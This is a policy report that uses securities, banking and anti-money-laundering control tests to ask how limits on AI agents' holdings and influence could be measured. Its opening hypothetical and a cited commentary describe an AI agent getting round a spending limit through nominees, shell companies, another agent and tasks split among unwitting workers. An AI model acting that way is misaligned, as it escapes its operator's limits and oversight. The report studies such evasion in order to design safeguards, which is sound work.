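# Legal tests of ownership and control as models for limiting what AI agents hold and influence

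## What a limit on an AI agent's holdings would have to measure

A control test is a legal rule for deciding whether one party controls another party or an asset. Lawmakers need such rules because the person named on a share register or bank account is often not the one who makes the decisions. They have written control tests for stock markets, banks, sanctions, foreign investment, broadcasting and money laundering, and investors and their lawyers have looked for ways around all of them. That record is useful for limiting how much an AI agent can hold or influence, because an agent, too, can direct property held in other people's names.

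An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps toward a goal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts AI agents with language models that only produce content on request. An agent with an open-ended goal makes a plan and carries it out with tools such as search engines and spreadsheets, under limited human oversight. The person or firm that runs the agent is its operator. Lawyers use "agent" in an older sense, for someone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. This report uses "legal agent" for that sense.

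### Spending limits and control limits

Suppose a shop runs an AI agent that orders its supplies and can spend up to $10,000 a month from one account. A warehouse firm runs another AI agent, with $50,000 in its account, and has set it up to follow the shop agent's instructions. The shop's agent pays $500 to form a company. It then pays a contractor $1,000 to hold all of the company's shares, serve as its only director and follow the agent's instructions in both roles. The company takes in $200,000 from customers. At the end of the month, the shop's agent has spent only $1,500 of its $10,000 limit, but it can direct the use of $250,000 held in other names.

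The combination is hypothetical, but several of the steps have counterparts in current practice. Lichtenberg, in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), describes how Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run shops and cafés, puts a lead agent in charge of sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. When one café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. AI agents can also hire strangers for single tasks. On the website RentAHuman, agents search profiles by skill, location and price, post a task and pay the person who completes it (JURIST, *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, 2026). The JURIST commentary warns that an agent could split one goal into many harmless-looking errands for separate workers, none of whom sees the whole. Likewise, a contractor who holds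 shares for an agent might not know that other contractors are doing the same.

The shop's limit fails because it measures a flow, the money that leaves one account in a month. A control limit would measure a stock, meaning everything whose use the agent can decide at a given moment, no matter whose name it is in. An agent can spend a lot without gaining control, or gain control without spending much. An agent that books $9,000 of flights for its operator has used most of its budget but controls nothing more than it did before. Kolt discusses the opposite case, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. A budget of $100,000 does not limit what the agent directs once the money has grown tenfold. Kolt also lists as an open question whether the agent may delegate parts of the job to other agents, human or AI. Capping the balance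 in the agent's own account would not help much either, because in the shop example that balance never rises.

At the end of 2026, most of the controls that consumers have over AI agents concern permissions and payments. These agents can now browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts that their users connect. OpenAI's dots are a prominent example, and the company extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, according to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. A dot might find that a television has become cheaper since its user bought one, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot has its own computer as well as the connected apps, and the user chooses what it may do alone and can pause it at any time.

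OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check every time an agent pays. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a fingerprint or face scan, and the payment network then issues a token that stands in for the card number. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Amazon, by contrast, stops agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets.

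These measures can prevent much unwanted buying but would do little about the contractor's company. A user who approved the $500 formation fee would see a small payment to an incorporation service and would not learn what the company would later own or who would decide how to vote its shares.

### In whose name an agent acts

Legally, what an AI agent handles normally belongs to a person or a firm. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes this as delegation, in which software carries out the operations, including payments to other agents, while the legal principal (the party on whose behalf it acts) remains a human or an institution. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent called Luna, follows this pattern. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs is their formal employer. Andon Labs also signed the shop's three-year lease, according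 to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

The pattern has weak spots. JURIST points out that when an agent on RentAHuman hires someone, the contract has to belong to somebody, and that the candidates include the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account and the platform. A bank opens an account only after identity checks, but Gong notes that software can control an address on a public blockchain and deal with financial protocols without a bank account. The law may also change. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes a draft Delaware bill that would let AI agents manage a new kind of company, though no legislator had introduced it at the time. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, reports that such a company could sign contracts, own property and be sued.

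A cap on what an AI agent owns would currently restrict almost nothing. The shop's agent legally owns no money, either before or after it hires the contractor. An effective limit would have to measure what the agent can direct, and company law offers many ways to direct property without owning it.

### How people control what they do not own

A share of ownership in a company usually gives its holder a claim on part of the profits and a vote in the election of directors, who oversee the managers and decide how the company uses its money. Someone with more than half of the votes can normally choose the board. A person who pays for 51 percent of the shares can therefore direct all of the company's assets, including those bought with other people's money.

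Shareholders can also transfer their votes without transferring their shares. Delaware law is a convenient guide to the methods because, by Quinn's account, more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there. The simplest method is a proxy, an authorisation to vote someone else's shares. A shareholder can usually withdraw a proxy, but under the Delaware Code's *Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations*, it is irrevocable if it is written as irrevocable and its holder has a sufficient legal interest in the shares or in the corporation generally.

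The Delaware Code allows two or more shareholders to sign a voting agreement, which binds them to vote as it provides or by a procedure they have agreed on. They can go further and set up a voting trust. In an ordinary trust, a person called the settlor transfers assets to a trustee, who manages them for others, the beneficiaries. In a voting trust, as the Delaware Code's *Voting trusts and other voting agreements* (2021) defines it, shareholders transfer their shares to a trustee to give the trustee the right to vote them.

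A company can own shares in other companies, and a holding company exists mainly to do so. A company that another company controls is its subsidiary. A subsidiary can have subsidiaries of its own, so the person who makes the decisions may be several layers above the company that holds the money.

All of these arrangements separate legal ownership from beneficial ownership. The legal owner is the person or company named on the title, account or register. The beneficial owner is the person who actually controls the asset or profits from it, though each law defines that person a little differently. *Unmasking Control* (Berkhout and Fernando, 2022), a guide from the International Monetary Fund, explains the definition that most anti-money-laundering rules follow, set by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. It covers anyone who ultimately owns or controls a company, including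 through a chain of other companies, and anyone who can direct its affairs without owning any part of it. The contractor in the shop example is a nominee, someone who holds an asset in their own name on another's behalf.

Berkhout and Fernando stress that under this definition a beneficial owner is always a human being. An official who applied it to the contractor's company could not name the AI agent, even though the agent makes the decisions. The official would have to name a human, and the most likely candidate, the shop's owner, may never have heard of the company.

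### Five questions for any control test

Control tests differ greatly in their wording, but each has to answer the same five questions.

1. *What does the test count?* It may count shares, votes, money, seats on a board, rights under a contract or the practical power to direct decisions. If a limit counts only the balance in the shop agent's account, the total stays under $10,000. If it counts the power to direct, the total is $250,000 higher.
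2. *Whose interests does it attribute to whom?* Attribution means counting an interest that one party holds as if another party held it. Without a rule of attribution, the contractor's shares are simply the contractor's.
3. *How do interests pass through layers?* If a person owns 60 percent of a company that owns 60 percent of a second company, a lawmaker could treat the person's interest in the second company as 60 percent, as 36 percent (60 percent of 60 percent) or as nothing at all.
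4. *Whom does it aggregate?* Aggregation means adding together the interests of several parties and testing the total. Many laws do this to holders who are acting in concert, that is, who coordinate so closely that the law treats them as one. For the shop's agent and the warehouse's agent, the outcome would depend on how much coordination the law required and on what evidence could prove it.
5. *What happens above the line?* The holder may have to report the holding, ask permission for it or give it up.

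Attribution and aggregation are easy to confuse. If a contractor holds shares purely on an agent's instructions, attribution assigns the whole interest to the agent or its operator. If two investors with 3 percent each agree to vote together, aggregation combines their holdings into a group with 6 percent, but each investor keeps a real interest of their own.

The design of a test depends on what happens when a holder crosses its threshold. A disclosure threshold is a level above which holders must report what they have but may keep it. Knobel notes in *Beneficial ownership definitions*, a brief for the Tax Justice Network, that securities regulators usually set theirs at 5 percent. A cap is a level that a holder may not exceed unless the authorities make an exception. An approval requirement falls between the two, since the buyer must apply before crossing the threshold and the authority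 decides case by case. Lawmakers can set a disclosure threshold low because a mistaken report does the holder little harm, whereas a mistaken cap can force someone to sell. For AI agents, a cap also needs someone with the power to enforce it. A payment network can decline a purchase, but it cannot block a contractor's promise to vote as an agent directs.

### Fixed lines and judgments about facts

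A fixed-line test depends only on a number, such as 25 percent of the votes, while a facts-based test requires someone to weigh all the circumstances. Many laws use both. AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-money-laundering agency, defines a beneficial owner as an individual who owns at least 25 percent of a customer or controls it. Control means the ability to influence or direct the customer's decisions, directly or indirectly.

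Fixed thresholds are predictable and easy to apply, but they measure control crudely. In Knobel's example, Paul owns 30 percent of a company and Mary owns 70. Under the common rule of "more than 25 percent", both must register as beneficial owners, although Mary can always outvote Paul. A threshold can also miss whoever is in control, and this error matters more for AI agents. If five contractors each held 20 percent of a company and all took instructions from one agent, none of them would exceed the threshold. Knobel also observes that someone with no shares can control a company through a power of attorney, a set of commercial contracts or influence over a relative.

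A facts-based test can in principle reach all of these people, if somebody investigates and interprets the facts correctly. Knobel cites a Jersey court decision, the Esteem case, about a trust that Sheikh Fahad had set up. The trustees carried out numerous transactions at his request and never refused one. The court still found that he had not kept control, because the trustees might have considered each request in good faith and found it reasonable. A human director who approved every proposal from an AI agent could offer the same defence, perhaps truthfully.

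Knobel also expects that an experienced official may notice something odd about a company and inquire further, while an inexperienced or unwilling one will not unless the law requires it. The brief therefore recommends some mechanical checks alongside the general test of control, such as registering everyone who holds a power of attorney or can move money out of a company's bank account. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent would be a list of every account it can operate. In the shop example, even a complete list would leave out the warehouse's account and the contractor's company, because the agent reaches both by giving instructions to somebody else.

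## Securities disclosure: the 5 percent line, groups and derivatives

US securities law combines a fixed threshold with a judgment about facts. Under section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, anyone who acquires beneficial ownership of more than 5 percent of a class of a listed company's voting shares must report it publicly. Calculating the percentage is simple, but someone first has to decide whose shares to count, and that depends on who can direct the shares.

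Congress added section 13(d) in the Williams Act of 1968. Buyers were taking over companies through tender offers, which are offers to buy shares directly from shareholders, and shareholders often had to decide whether to sell while knowing little about the buyer. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described the section's goal in *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011) as alerting the market to any large, rapid accumulation of shares that might shift control of a company. A companion provision, section 13(g), covers large holders whom section 13(d) misses, such as founders who owned their shares before the company registered them. Both sections require holders above a threshold to disclose their stakes but don't limit how much they can own.

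### Whose shares count

Rule 13d-3 defines a beneficial owner, and its current text appears as *Determination of beneficial owner* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A person is the beneficial owner of a share if they have, or share with someone else, either voting power or investment power. Voting power is the power to vote the share or to direct how another person votes it. Investment power is the power to sell it or to direct its sale. Either power can be direct or indirect, and it can come from a contract, an understanding, a relationship or anything else.

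This definition does not depend on profit. A manager who votes a pension fund's shares is a beneficial owner even with no money of their own in the company. A person who collects every dividend but can neither vote nor sell the shares is not a beneficial owner. The rule is therefore a promising model for AI agents, which direct property without profiting from it.

Suppose the contractor in the shop example held 6 percent of a listed company and voted as the shop's agent directed. The duty to report falls on persons, so the rule would have to apply to the agent's operator. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, have answered a similar question about human advisers in a list of interpretations that the SEC (2017) last updated in November 2026. A shareholder who has handed all authority over its shares to an investment adviser must still report them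 if it can take that authority back within 60 days. An operator can usually shut down or re-instruct an AI agent much faster than that, so it would still have to report shares held in its own name. The contractor's shares are a harder case, because the operator could stop the agent's instructions but might have no right to give the contractor new ones.

The duty to file also applies to holders who cross the line by accident. In another of the staff's examples, a customer tells a broker to buy up to 4.9 percent of a company, and the broker mistakenly buys more than 5 percent. The customer refuses to pay for the excess and orders the broker to sell it, but still has to file. An operator whose trading agent overshot its instructions could expect to have to file too.

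Rule 13d-3 also counts shares that a person has a right to acquire within 60 days, for example by exercising an option or revoking a trust. Suppose an investor owns 3 million of a company's 100 million shares and holds warrants to buy 3 million new shares from the company at any time. To calculate this investor's percentage, the rule adds the new shares to both the investor's holding and the company's total, which gives 6 million out of 103 million, or 5.8 percent. Other holders' percentages are still calculated on 100 million. If the investor acquired the warrants to influence control of the company, the shares count immediately, even if the warrants cannot be exercised within 60 days.

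Investors can legitimately stay below the line by holding convertible securities whose terms forbid any conversion that would take the holder above 5 percent. The SEC staff accept such a limit if it is binding, which means, among other things, that the holder cannot waive it and that it also applies to affiliates. Limits on AI agents could follow the same principle, with little weight given to a ceiling in an agent's settings if the agent or its operator could lift it at will.

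The last part of the definition covers evasion. A person who uses a trust, proxy, power of attorney or any other device to avoid becoming a beneficial owner, as part of a plan or scheme to evade the reporting requirements, counts as a beneficial owner anyway. A court can therefore disregard an arrangement that technically leaves the person without either of the two powers, but only if someone proves the plan or scheme.

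### When several holders become one

If two or more holders act together to acquire, hold, vote or sell a company's shares, the law treats them as a group, and the group as a single person. Three funds with 2 percent each have nothing to report separately. As a group they have 6 percent and must file. A group needs no written agreement. Courts look for a formal or informal understanding and accept circumstantial evidence of one, and the Second Circuit asks whether the members "combined in furtherance of a common objective". (Bank law goes further and presumes concerted action from certain relationships.)

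When investors form a group, the rules add their holdings together, but forming the group does not by itself make any member the beneficial owner of the others' shares. According to the SEC staff, that requires something more, such as a voting agreement that lets one fund direct how the others vote. If the first of the three funds could choose a board candidate and the other two had to vote for that candidate, the first fund would be the beneficial owner of all 6 percent. Contractors who all follow one AI agent would fit this case better than that of a group without such an agreement, since they would be carrying out instructions and might not know of each other.

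In two answers, the staff treated some coordinated share purchases more leniently than coordinated efforts to influence a company. Several large shareholders form a group when they jointly hire an adviser to talk a company out of a planned share offering. In an answer of November 17, 2026, the staff said that investors who negotiate together to buy new shares from a company, using one lead investor or the same lawyers, do not form a group through the negotiation alone. This holds if each investor decides independently whether to take part and the contract does not bind them to act together afterwards.

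The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) changed the rules but left the definition of a group largely alone, replacing most of the proposed amendments on groups with guidance about the existing standard. One amendment the SEC did adopt treats a group as acquiring any shares a member buys after the group has formed, not counting transfers between members. Under the guidance, if an investor who is about to file privately tells others so that they will buy first, and they buy because of the tip, all of them may have formed a group. That reasoning could extend to AI agents that pass each other signals, but applying it would require showing why a message was sent and why the recipient bought.

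### The long form, the short form and the line between them

A holder above 5 percent files either Schedule 13D or Schedule 13G. Hodgson Russ' *SEC Reporting Obligations under Section 13 of the Exchange Act* explains that both identify the holder, give the size of the stake and state whether the holder shares voting and investment power. On the longer Schedule 13D, the holder also discloses where the money came from, what it plans to do and what contracts it has concerning the company's securities. In July 2026 the SEC staff added that if a partnership raises money to run a campaign at one particular company and tells its investors so in advance, its Schedule 13D must name those investors.

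The shorter Schedule 13G is mainly for holders who do not seek to influence control. Banks, insurers, investment funds and similar institutions can use it for shares bought in the ordinary course of business. So can other passive investors with less than 20 percent. The 2023 amendments shortened the deadlines for both forms.

| Report | Old deadline | Current deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 13D, first report | 10 days after crossing 5 percent | 5 business days after crossing |
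| Schedule 13D, material change | "Promptly" | 2 business days |
| Schedule 13G, passive investor's first report | 10 days after crossing 5 percent | 5 business days after crossing |
| Schedule 13G, institution's first report | 45 days after the end of the year | 45 days after the end of the quarter |

The 10-day period had stood for more than 50 years. The SEC justified shortening it by citing advances in technology and the harm to investors who trade without knowing about a large buyer. Even five business days is a long time for software that can place orders continuously. A disclosure rule for AI agents could set a much shorter deadline, because the same software could prepare the report.

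Many large investors want to keep the short form and still talk to the companies they invest in. They lose it if they hold their shares with the purpose or effect of "changing or influencing" control. Control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, by contract or otherwise. Under the staff's February 2025 guidance, a shareholder may tell managers what it thinks about executive pay and how that view may affect its vote. If it says or implies that it will vote against the company's directors unless they change the pay policy, it may lose the short form. A shareholder that calls for a sale of the company or the election of rival directors cannot use the short form.

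The guidance immediately led investors to pull back from meetings for a time, but they then adapted by sending agendas in advance and opening with disclaimers about the purpose of the conversation, according to Mayer Brown's *New Schedule 13D and 13G CFIs* (2026). In three further answers published on September 2, 2026, the staff said that a holder does not lose the short form merely by accepting a company's invitation to discuss its votes, by telling someone who is soliciting proxies what it thinks, or by asking a company to clarify its filings.

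The staff distinguish between giving an opinion and applying pressure, though a single sentence can do both. The distinction doesn't depend on how many shares the investor holds. To apply such a test to an AI agent, an official would need the agent's messages and some idea of how their recipients understood them. Disclaimers would prove little, as two hedge funds found when they sought seats on a railroad's board.

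### CSX and the fund that owned no shares

In 2006 The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), a London hedge fund, decided that the American railroad CSX would be worth more under different policies and began to build a position through total return swaps. In these swaps, a bank pays the fund whatever a given number of shares earns, and the fund pays the bank interest on what those shares would have cost, plus any fall in their price.

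Suppose the swap covers 1 million shares priced at $40. Over a year the price rises to $46 and the company pays a dividend of $1 a share, so the bank owes the fund $7 million. The fund owes the bank $2 million, which is 5 percent interest on $40 million. Its net gain is $5 million, the same as if it had borrowed $40 million and bought the shares. If the price had fallen to $34, the fund would have lost $7 million after the same dividend and interest.

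The bank does not want to bet against its client, so it normally buys 1 million shares as a hedge, and gains on the shares offset its losses on the swap. The bank legally owns the shares and can vote them, although it has almost no economic stake in the company. The fund has the gains and losses but no right to vote. If the swap is "cash-settled", the fund also has no right to receive the shares at the end.

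Judge Kaplan's 2008 trial decision in *CSX Corporation v. The Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP* describes how TCI built its position. The fund had swaps on 1.7 percent of CSX's shares at the end of October 2006, 8.8 percent at the end of the year and 13.6 percent by mid-February 2007, when it owned no shares. Yet a TCI partner had told CSX that the fund could convert its swaps into shares at any time, and in February he said that it "owned" 14 percent. TCI spread the swaps over eight banks so that none would have to buy more than 5 percent of the shares as a hedge and report the holding.

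TCI started buying shares in the spring of 2007, when it expected a fight over board seats. Late that year it moved swaps on about 9 percent of CSX from six of the banks to the other two, Deutsche Bank and Citigroup. TCI gave credit risk as one reason. But its founder, Christopher Hohn, testified that he and a partner had discussed whether these banks would be helpful in a vote, and a hedge fund inside Deutsche Bank had its own stake in CSX.

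Meanwhile a second hedge fund, 3G Capital, had been buying CSX shares and talking to TCI. The two did not report themselves as a group until December 2007, and in January they proposed candidates for the board. CSX sued them for disclosing too late.

Kaplan saw persuasive arguments that TCI was already the beneficial owner of at least some of the banks' shares under the ordinary definition. He did not need to decide this, because the clause on plans or schemes applied. TCI had used swaps to prevent beneficial ownership from arising and so avoid disclosure. A week earlier, the SEC's staff had advised the court to take a narrower view of the clause, which Willkie's *Federal District Court Rejects SEC Staff Position* (2008) describes as requiring a sham or a false appearance. Kaplan also found that TCI and 3G had formed a group by February 13, 2007, ten months before they said so. The funds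 had opened conversations by saying they were not forming a group, but he dismissed these statements as "incantations".

CSX gained little from its victory. Kaplan ordered the funds not to break section 13(d) again but held that precedent barred him from blocking their votes. Four of the funds' five candidates won board seats at the June 2008 shareholder meeting, according to the blog post *Question Over Cash-Settled Derivatives Remains Unresolved* (2011).

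In 2011 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit left open the main question of when a swap makes a fund the beneficial owner of a bank's hedge shares, because its three judges disagreed. They considered only the shares that TCI and 3G owned outright, which together had passed 5 percent on April 10, 2007. The judges sent the case back to determine whether the funds had formed a group to acquire shares by that date, and they cancelled the order against future violations. They agreed with Kaplan that the funds could vote, because shareholders had received the disclosure about six months before the meeting, late but in time to use it.

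One of the three, Judge Winter, did address swaps, concluding that a fund is not the beneficial owner of a bank's hedge shares unless the two have an agreement or understanding about buying, voting or handing over those shares. Without one, a fund that wants votes has to end its swaps and buy shares at the market price. Winter also thought investors needed a predictable rule, even an incomplete one, more than litigation over their states of mind.

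Kaplan would reply that banks do not need an agreement, because they want more swap business and know how their client hopes they will vote. Even a bank that declines to vote makes the remaining votes count for more. When the swaps end, the banks' shares come onto the market at a time the fund has chosen.

TCI's behaviour supports both judges. It bought shares as the fight approached, which suggests that it did not trust swaps to deliver votes, but it also kept most of its swaps and moved them to banks it thought might help. Kaplan's point about incentives matters more for AI agents. A contractor who hopes for another job may learn an agent's goals without receiving an instruction, and a control test based only on instructions would miss that influence.

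The SEC has since moved closer to Winter. In 2023 it abandoned a proposal to treat certain holders of cash-settled derivatives as beneficial owners, but made clear that anyone who files a Schedule 13D must list such derivatives there. In July 2026 its staff stated that a standard cash-settled swap does not by itself make a fund that holds it a beneficial owner or show a scheme to evade. That changes if the fund uses the swap to direct how the bank votes its shares or to arrange in advance to buy them. There is a scheme only if the fund knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the swap would create a false appearance of a purely economic interest. The staff cite the same 2008 letter that Kaplan had declined to follow. The law firm Olshan tells clients in *SEC Issues New Interpretation Q&As Relating to Formation of Investment Vehicles* (2026) that this should reassure those who use swaps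 to build an economic interest in a company.

### Votes without money, money without votes

The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black had described the general problem in *The New Vote Buying* (2006), which Kaplan cites. The law lets shareholders choose directors because shareholders gain or lose with the company and so bear the cost of choosing badly. Derivatives and share lending let investors separate the vote from this economic interest.

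Hu and Black call an investor with more votes than economic interest an "empty voter". In their best-known example, the hedge fund Perry owned shares in King Pharmaceuticals in 2004, when another drug company, Mylan, had agreed to buy King at a high price. Perry bought almost 10 percent of Mylan and hedged away the risk. It could then vote its Mylan shares for the purchase, which would bring it a profit on its King shares, without losing money if Mylan overpaid.

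The reverse case is "hidden ownership", an economic interest larger than the one the investor has disclosed. Hu and Black also call the interest "morphable" if the investor can quickly turn it into votes, as TCI told CSX it could do with its swaps.

An AI agent that directs a contractor's vote would be an extreme kind of empty voter, since it has no money of its own at stake. A test based on profits would identify the contractor's customers or the operator and could miss the agent. Voting power is the better measure here, but two German takeovers in 2008 showed that a test limited to voting rights can also fail, because an investor may wait until the last moment to acquire them.

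### Schaeffler and Porsche

In 2008, German law required investors to report shareholdings of 3 percent or more and rights to receive shares of 5 percent or more, but it did not count cash-settled derivatives. That July, Schaeffler, a family-owned bearing maker, announced a bid for Continental, a car-parts and tyre company about three times its size. Schaeffler held just under 3 percent in shares and just under 5 percent in rights to receive shares, so it had reported neither. It also had cash-settled swaps with Merrill Lynch on about 28 percent of Continental's shares. Together, these gave it an economic interest of about 36 percent before the public knew. The German regulator, BaFin, investigated and found no breach of the disclosure rules.

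The carmaker Porsche's large shareholding in Volkswagen was public, but the size of its options was not. On October 26, 2008, Porsche announced that it held 42.6 percent of Volkswagen's ordinary shares and cash-settled options on another 31.5 percent, a total of 74.1 percent. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20 percent. If the banks on the other side of the options had hedged with shares, less than 6 percent of the ordinary shares were left to trade.

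Many investors had sold Volkswagen short, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. They now had to find shares to return, but too few were available. The price rose from about €210 to more than €1,000 within two trading days. Concentration that outsiders could not see caused this damage before Porsche had voted any of the shares behind its options.

European lawmakers responded by counting the derivatives. Britain had already planned such a rule and applied it from June 2009. Germany followed in 2012, and a 2013 amendment to the European Union's Transparency Directive extended the duty to all member states. Investors there must add cash-settled instruments to their shares, weighting each by how closely its value follows the share price, whether or not they have any understanding with the bank.

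The European rule would have required TCI to report its swaps within weeks of starting, while the American staff's current reading would have required a report only if somebody could show an arrangement about votes or shares. The European rule is easier to enforce because an official can check a number without determining anyone's intent, but it also requires reports from investors who never wanted influence.

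### How often holders file late

Enforcement figures give only a rough idea of how many people break the disclosure rules. The SEC has occasionally searched its database for late reports and charged many filers at once. In September 2014 it charged 34 people and companies over late reports of large stakes and of insiders' trades, and 33 of them paid a total of $2.6 million to settle. In a similar sweep in September 2024, 23 people and firms settled for a total of more than $3.8 million. These figures cover only the filers the SEC chose to pursue, probably a small part of all who were late. They also leave out anyone who never filed, because the database contains only filed reports. Undisclosed groups are even harder to count. The evidence on TCI and 3G emerged because CSX could afford a lawsuit and a court could order the funds to hand over their emails.

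Lucian Bebchuk, Alon Brav, Robert Jackson and Wei Jiang, in *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors* (2013), examined about 2,000 filings by activist hedge funds from 1994 to 2007 and found a median disclosed stake of 6.3 percent. This suggests that most of the funds did not use the old 10-day window to build very large positions. The study measured reported stakes, so it would miss interests that funds kept off the form, as TCI did for most of 2007.

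Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter shares shows how much a buyer can gain by disclosing late. According to the SEC's complaint, as reported in NTD's *Elon Musk Settles SEC Lawsuit Over Twitter Disclosures, $1.5 Million Fine Imposed*, Musk passed 5 percent in March 2022 and disclosed his stake 11 days late. During the delay he bought more than $500 million of shares at prices that did not yet reflect his interest, and he held 9.2 percent by the time he reported. The SEC estimated that he saved $150 million at the expense of the people who sold to him. Musk called the delay inadvertent.

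The SEC sued Musk in January 2025. His lawyer said the agency had asked for more than $200 million the month before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million Over SEC Twitter Stake Case* (2026). In May 2026 the two sides agreed to settle for $1.5 million. The SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026) states that a trust in Musk's name would pay without admitting the allegations, and that the SEC would drop its claims against Musk personally. Musk did not have to give up the alleged saving.

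Judge Sparkle Sooknanan questioned why the trust was paying and whether Musk was receiving special treatment. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Defends Settlement With Musk After Judge Cites ‘Red Flags’*, the SEC replied that continuing the case would be risky and expensive and that the penalty would be a record for this type of case. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge approves Musk’s $1.5m SEC Twitter settlement despite ‘red flags’* that the judge approved the settlement in July 2026 while warning that it was a fraction of the alleged harm. The penalty is 1 percent of what the SEC said Musk had saved. If this penalty is the record, a large buyer who expects to gain from reporting late has had little financial reason to file on time.

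## Bank control: percentages, business relationships and "controlling influence"

A company that gains control of an American bank takes on far more obligations than an investor who crosses the 5 percent line in securities law, who has to file a form. Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, the company becomes a bank holding company. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can then examine it, set its capital requirements, restrict its other businesses and expect it to support the bank in a crisis. Congress wanted the companies that control banks to be financially strong and well managed, and it wanted to keep banking separate from commerce.

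Many investors want a large stake in a bank without this status, so they try to stop just short of control. Since 1970, the Federal Reserve has been working out where control begins.

### Three routes to control

Under the Act, one company controls another in any of three situations:

1. It owns, controls or has the power to vote 25 percent or more of any class of the other company's voting shares, directly or through other people.
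2. It controls, in any manner, the election of a majority of the directors.
3. The Federal Reserve finds, after notice and the chance of a hearing, that it exercises a "controlling influence" over management or policies.

The 1956 law contained only the two fixed lines. According to the Federal Reserve (2019), Congress added the controlling influence test in 1970 because a company could keep its investment below both lines and still direct the bank. Under the new test, an investor can have a controlling influence without being able to determine any particular decision, and a federal appeals court required only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank".

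For decades the Federal Reserve applied the "controlling influence" test case by case. It looked at the size of the stake, whether other large shareholders could resist the investor, who sat on the board, what the contracts allowed and how much business the two companies did together. Investors had to guess the result from past decisions and policy statements. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) set numerical thresholds for much of this practice, and the rule took effect on September 30, 2020.

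If an investor meets one of these thresholds, the Federal Reserve presumes that the investor has control, but the investor can try to prove otherwise. After a preliminary finding of control, the investor has 30 days to offer a plan for ending the relationship, apply for permission to keep it or contest the finding.

### The 2020 tiers

The table lists what triggers a presumption of control when a company also holds the given percentage of any class of the target's voting shares.

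| Investor's other ties to the target | 5 to 9.99% of votes | 10 to 14.99% | 15 to 24.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the board | 25% or more | 25% or more | 25% or more |
| Directors who can make or block major decisions | Any | Any | Any |
| Chair of the board | No presumption | No presumption | Yes |
| Share of a committee that can bind the target | No presumption | More than 25% | More than 25% |
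| Rival candidates for the board | No presumption | If they would bring its share of seats to 25% | If they would bring its share of seats to 25% |
| Business dealings, as a share of the target's yearly revenue or expenses | 10% or more | 5% or more | 2% or more |
| Dealings not on market terms | No presumption | Any | Any |
| Investor's employees or directors serving as senior officers | The chief executive, or any two | The chief executive, or any two | Any one |
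| Contract right that significantly restricts major decisions | Any | Any | Any |

The contract rights in the last row include vetoes over new lines of business, mergers, large investments, dividends and the hiring or pay of senior managers. A right to receive financial reports or to be consulted from time to time does not count. Ordinary loan agreements often contain such vetoes, so the Federal Reserve presumes control only when the holder also has at least 5 percent of a class of voting shares.

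Two other presumptions can apply even if a company holds no voting shares. A company is presumed to control a target if it holds one-third or more of the target's total equity, counting voting and non-voting shares together. A bank with $900 million of equity will probably listen to an investor who supplied $300 million of it, even if that investor's shares carry no votes. A company is also presumed to control a target if a management agreement lets it direct or significantly influence the target's general management or core decisions.

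Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021), an investor with less than 10 percent of every class of voting shares is presumed not to have control, provided it triggers none of the presumptions of control. Below 5 percent, most of the presumptions in the table do not apply. The law firm Troutman's *The Federal Reserve’s Final Rule for Determining Control* (2020) notes that such an investor may fill up to half of the board. Between 10 and 25 percent, an investor with no triggering ties is presumed neither to have control nor to lack it. The Federal Reserve can still weigh the facts, but it does not generally expect to find control.

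The bank rule counts more shares toward its percentages than securities law does. Rule 13d-3 counts shares that an investor can acquire within 60 days, whereas the bank rule generally counts all the shares an investor could ever acquire through an option or convertible security. Once a company holds 5 percent, the bank rule normally adds the shares of its directors, senior managers, controlling shareholders and their immediate families. It also attributes shares to anyone who restricts another holder's rights over them by agreement, with exceptions such as short-term revocable proxies. If the law treated an AI agent's agreement as its company's own, a contractor's promise to vote as the agent directs could therefore add the contractor's shares to the company's total.

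### An investor at 12 percent

Suppose an investment company holds 12 percent of the voting shares of a bank holding company and 28 percent of its total equity. Its representatives hold two of the nine board seats (22 percent) and one of the five seats (20 percent) on a committee that can approve loans. One of its employees serves as the bank's chief risk officer. It also sells software to the bank for $15 million a year at the market price. The bank's revenue is $500 million and its expenses are $400 million, so the contract makes up 3.75 percent of expenses. The investor has no vetoes.

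None of this triggers a presumption. Any one of these changes would:

- The investor gains a third director, which gives it 33 percent of the board.
- The software contract grows to $20 million, which is 5 percent of the bank's expenses.
- The chief risk officer becomes chief executive.
- The bank agrees not to sell any subsidiary without the investor's consent.

The investor could also trigger a presumption of control by buying another 3 percent of the voting shares. At 15 percent, the limit on business dealings falls to 2 percent and a single senior officer is enough, so two relationships that created no presumption at 12 percent would each create one.

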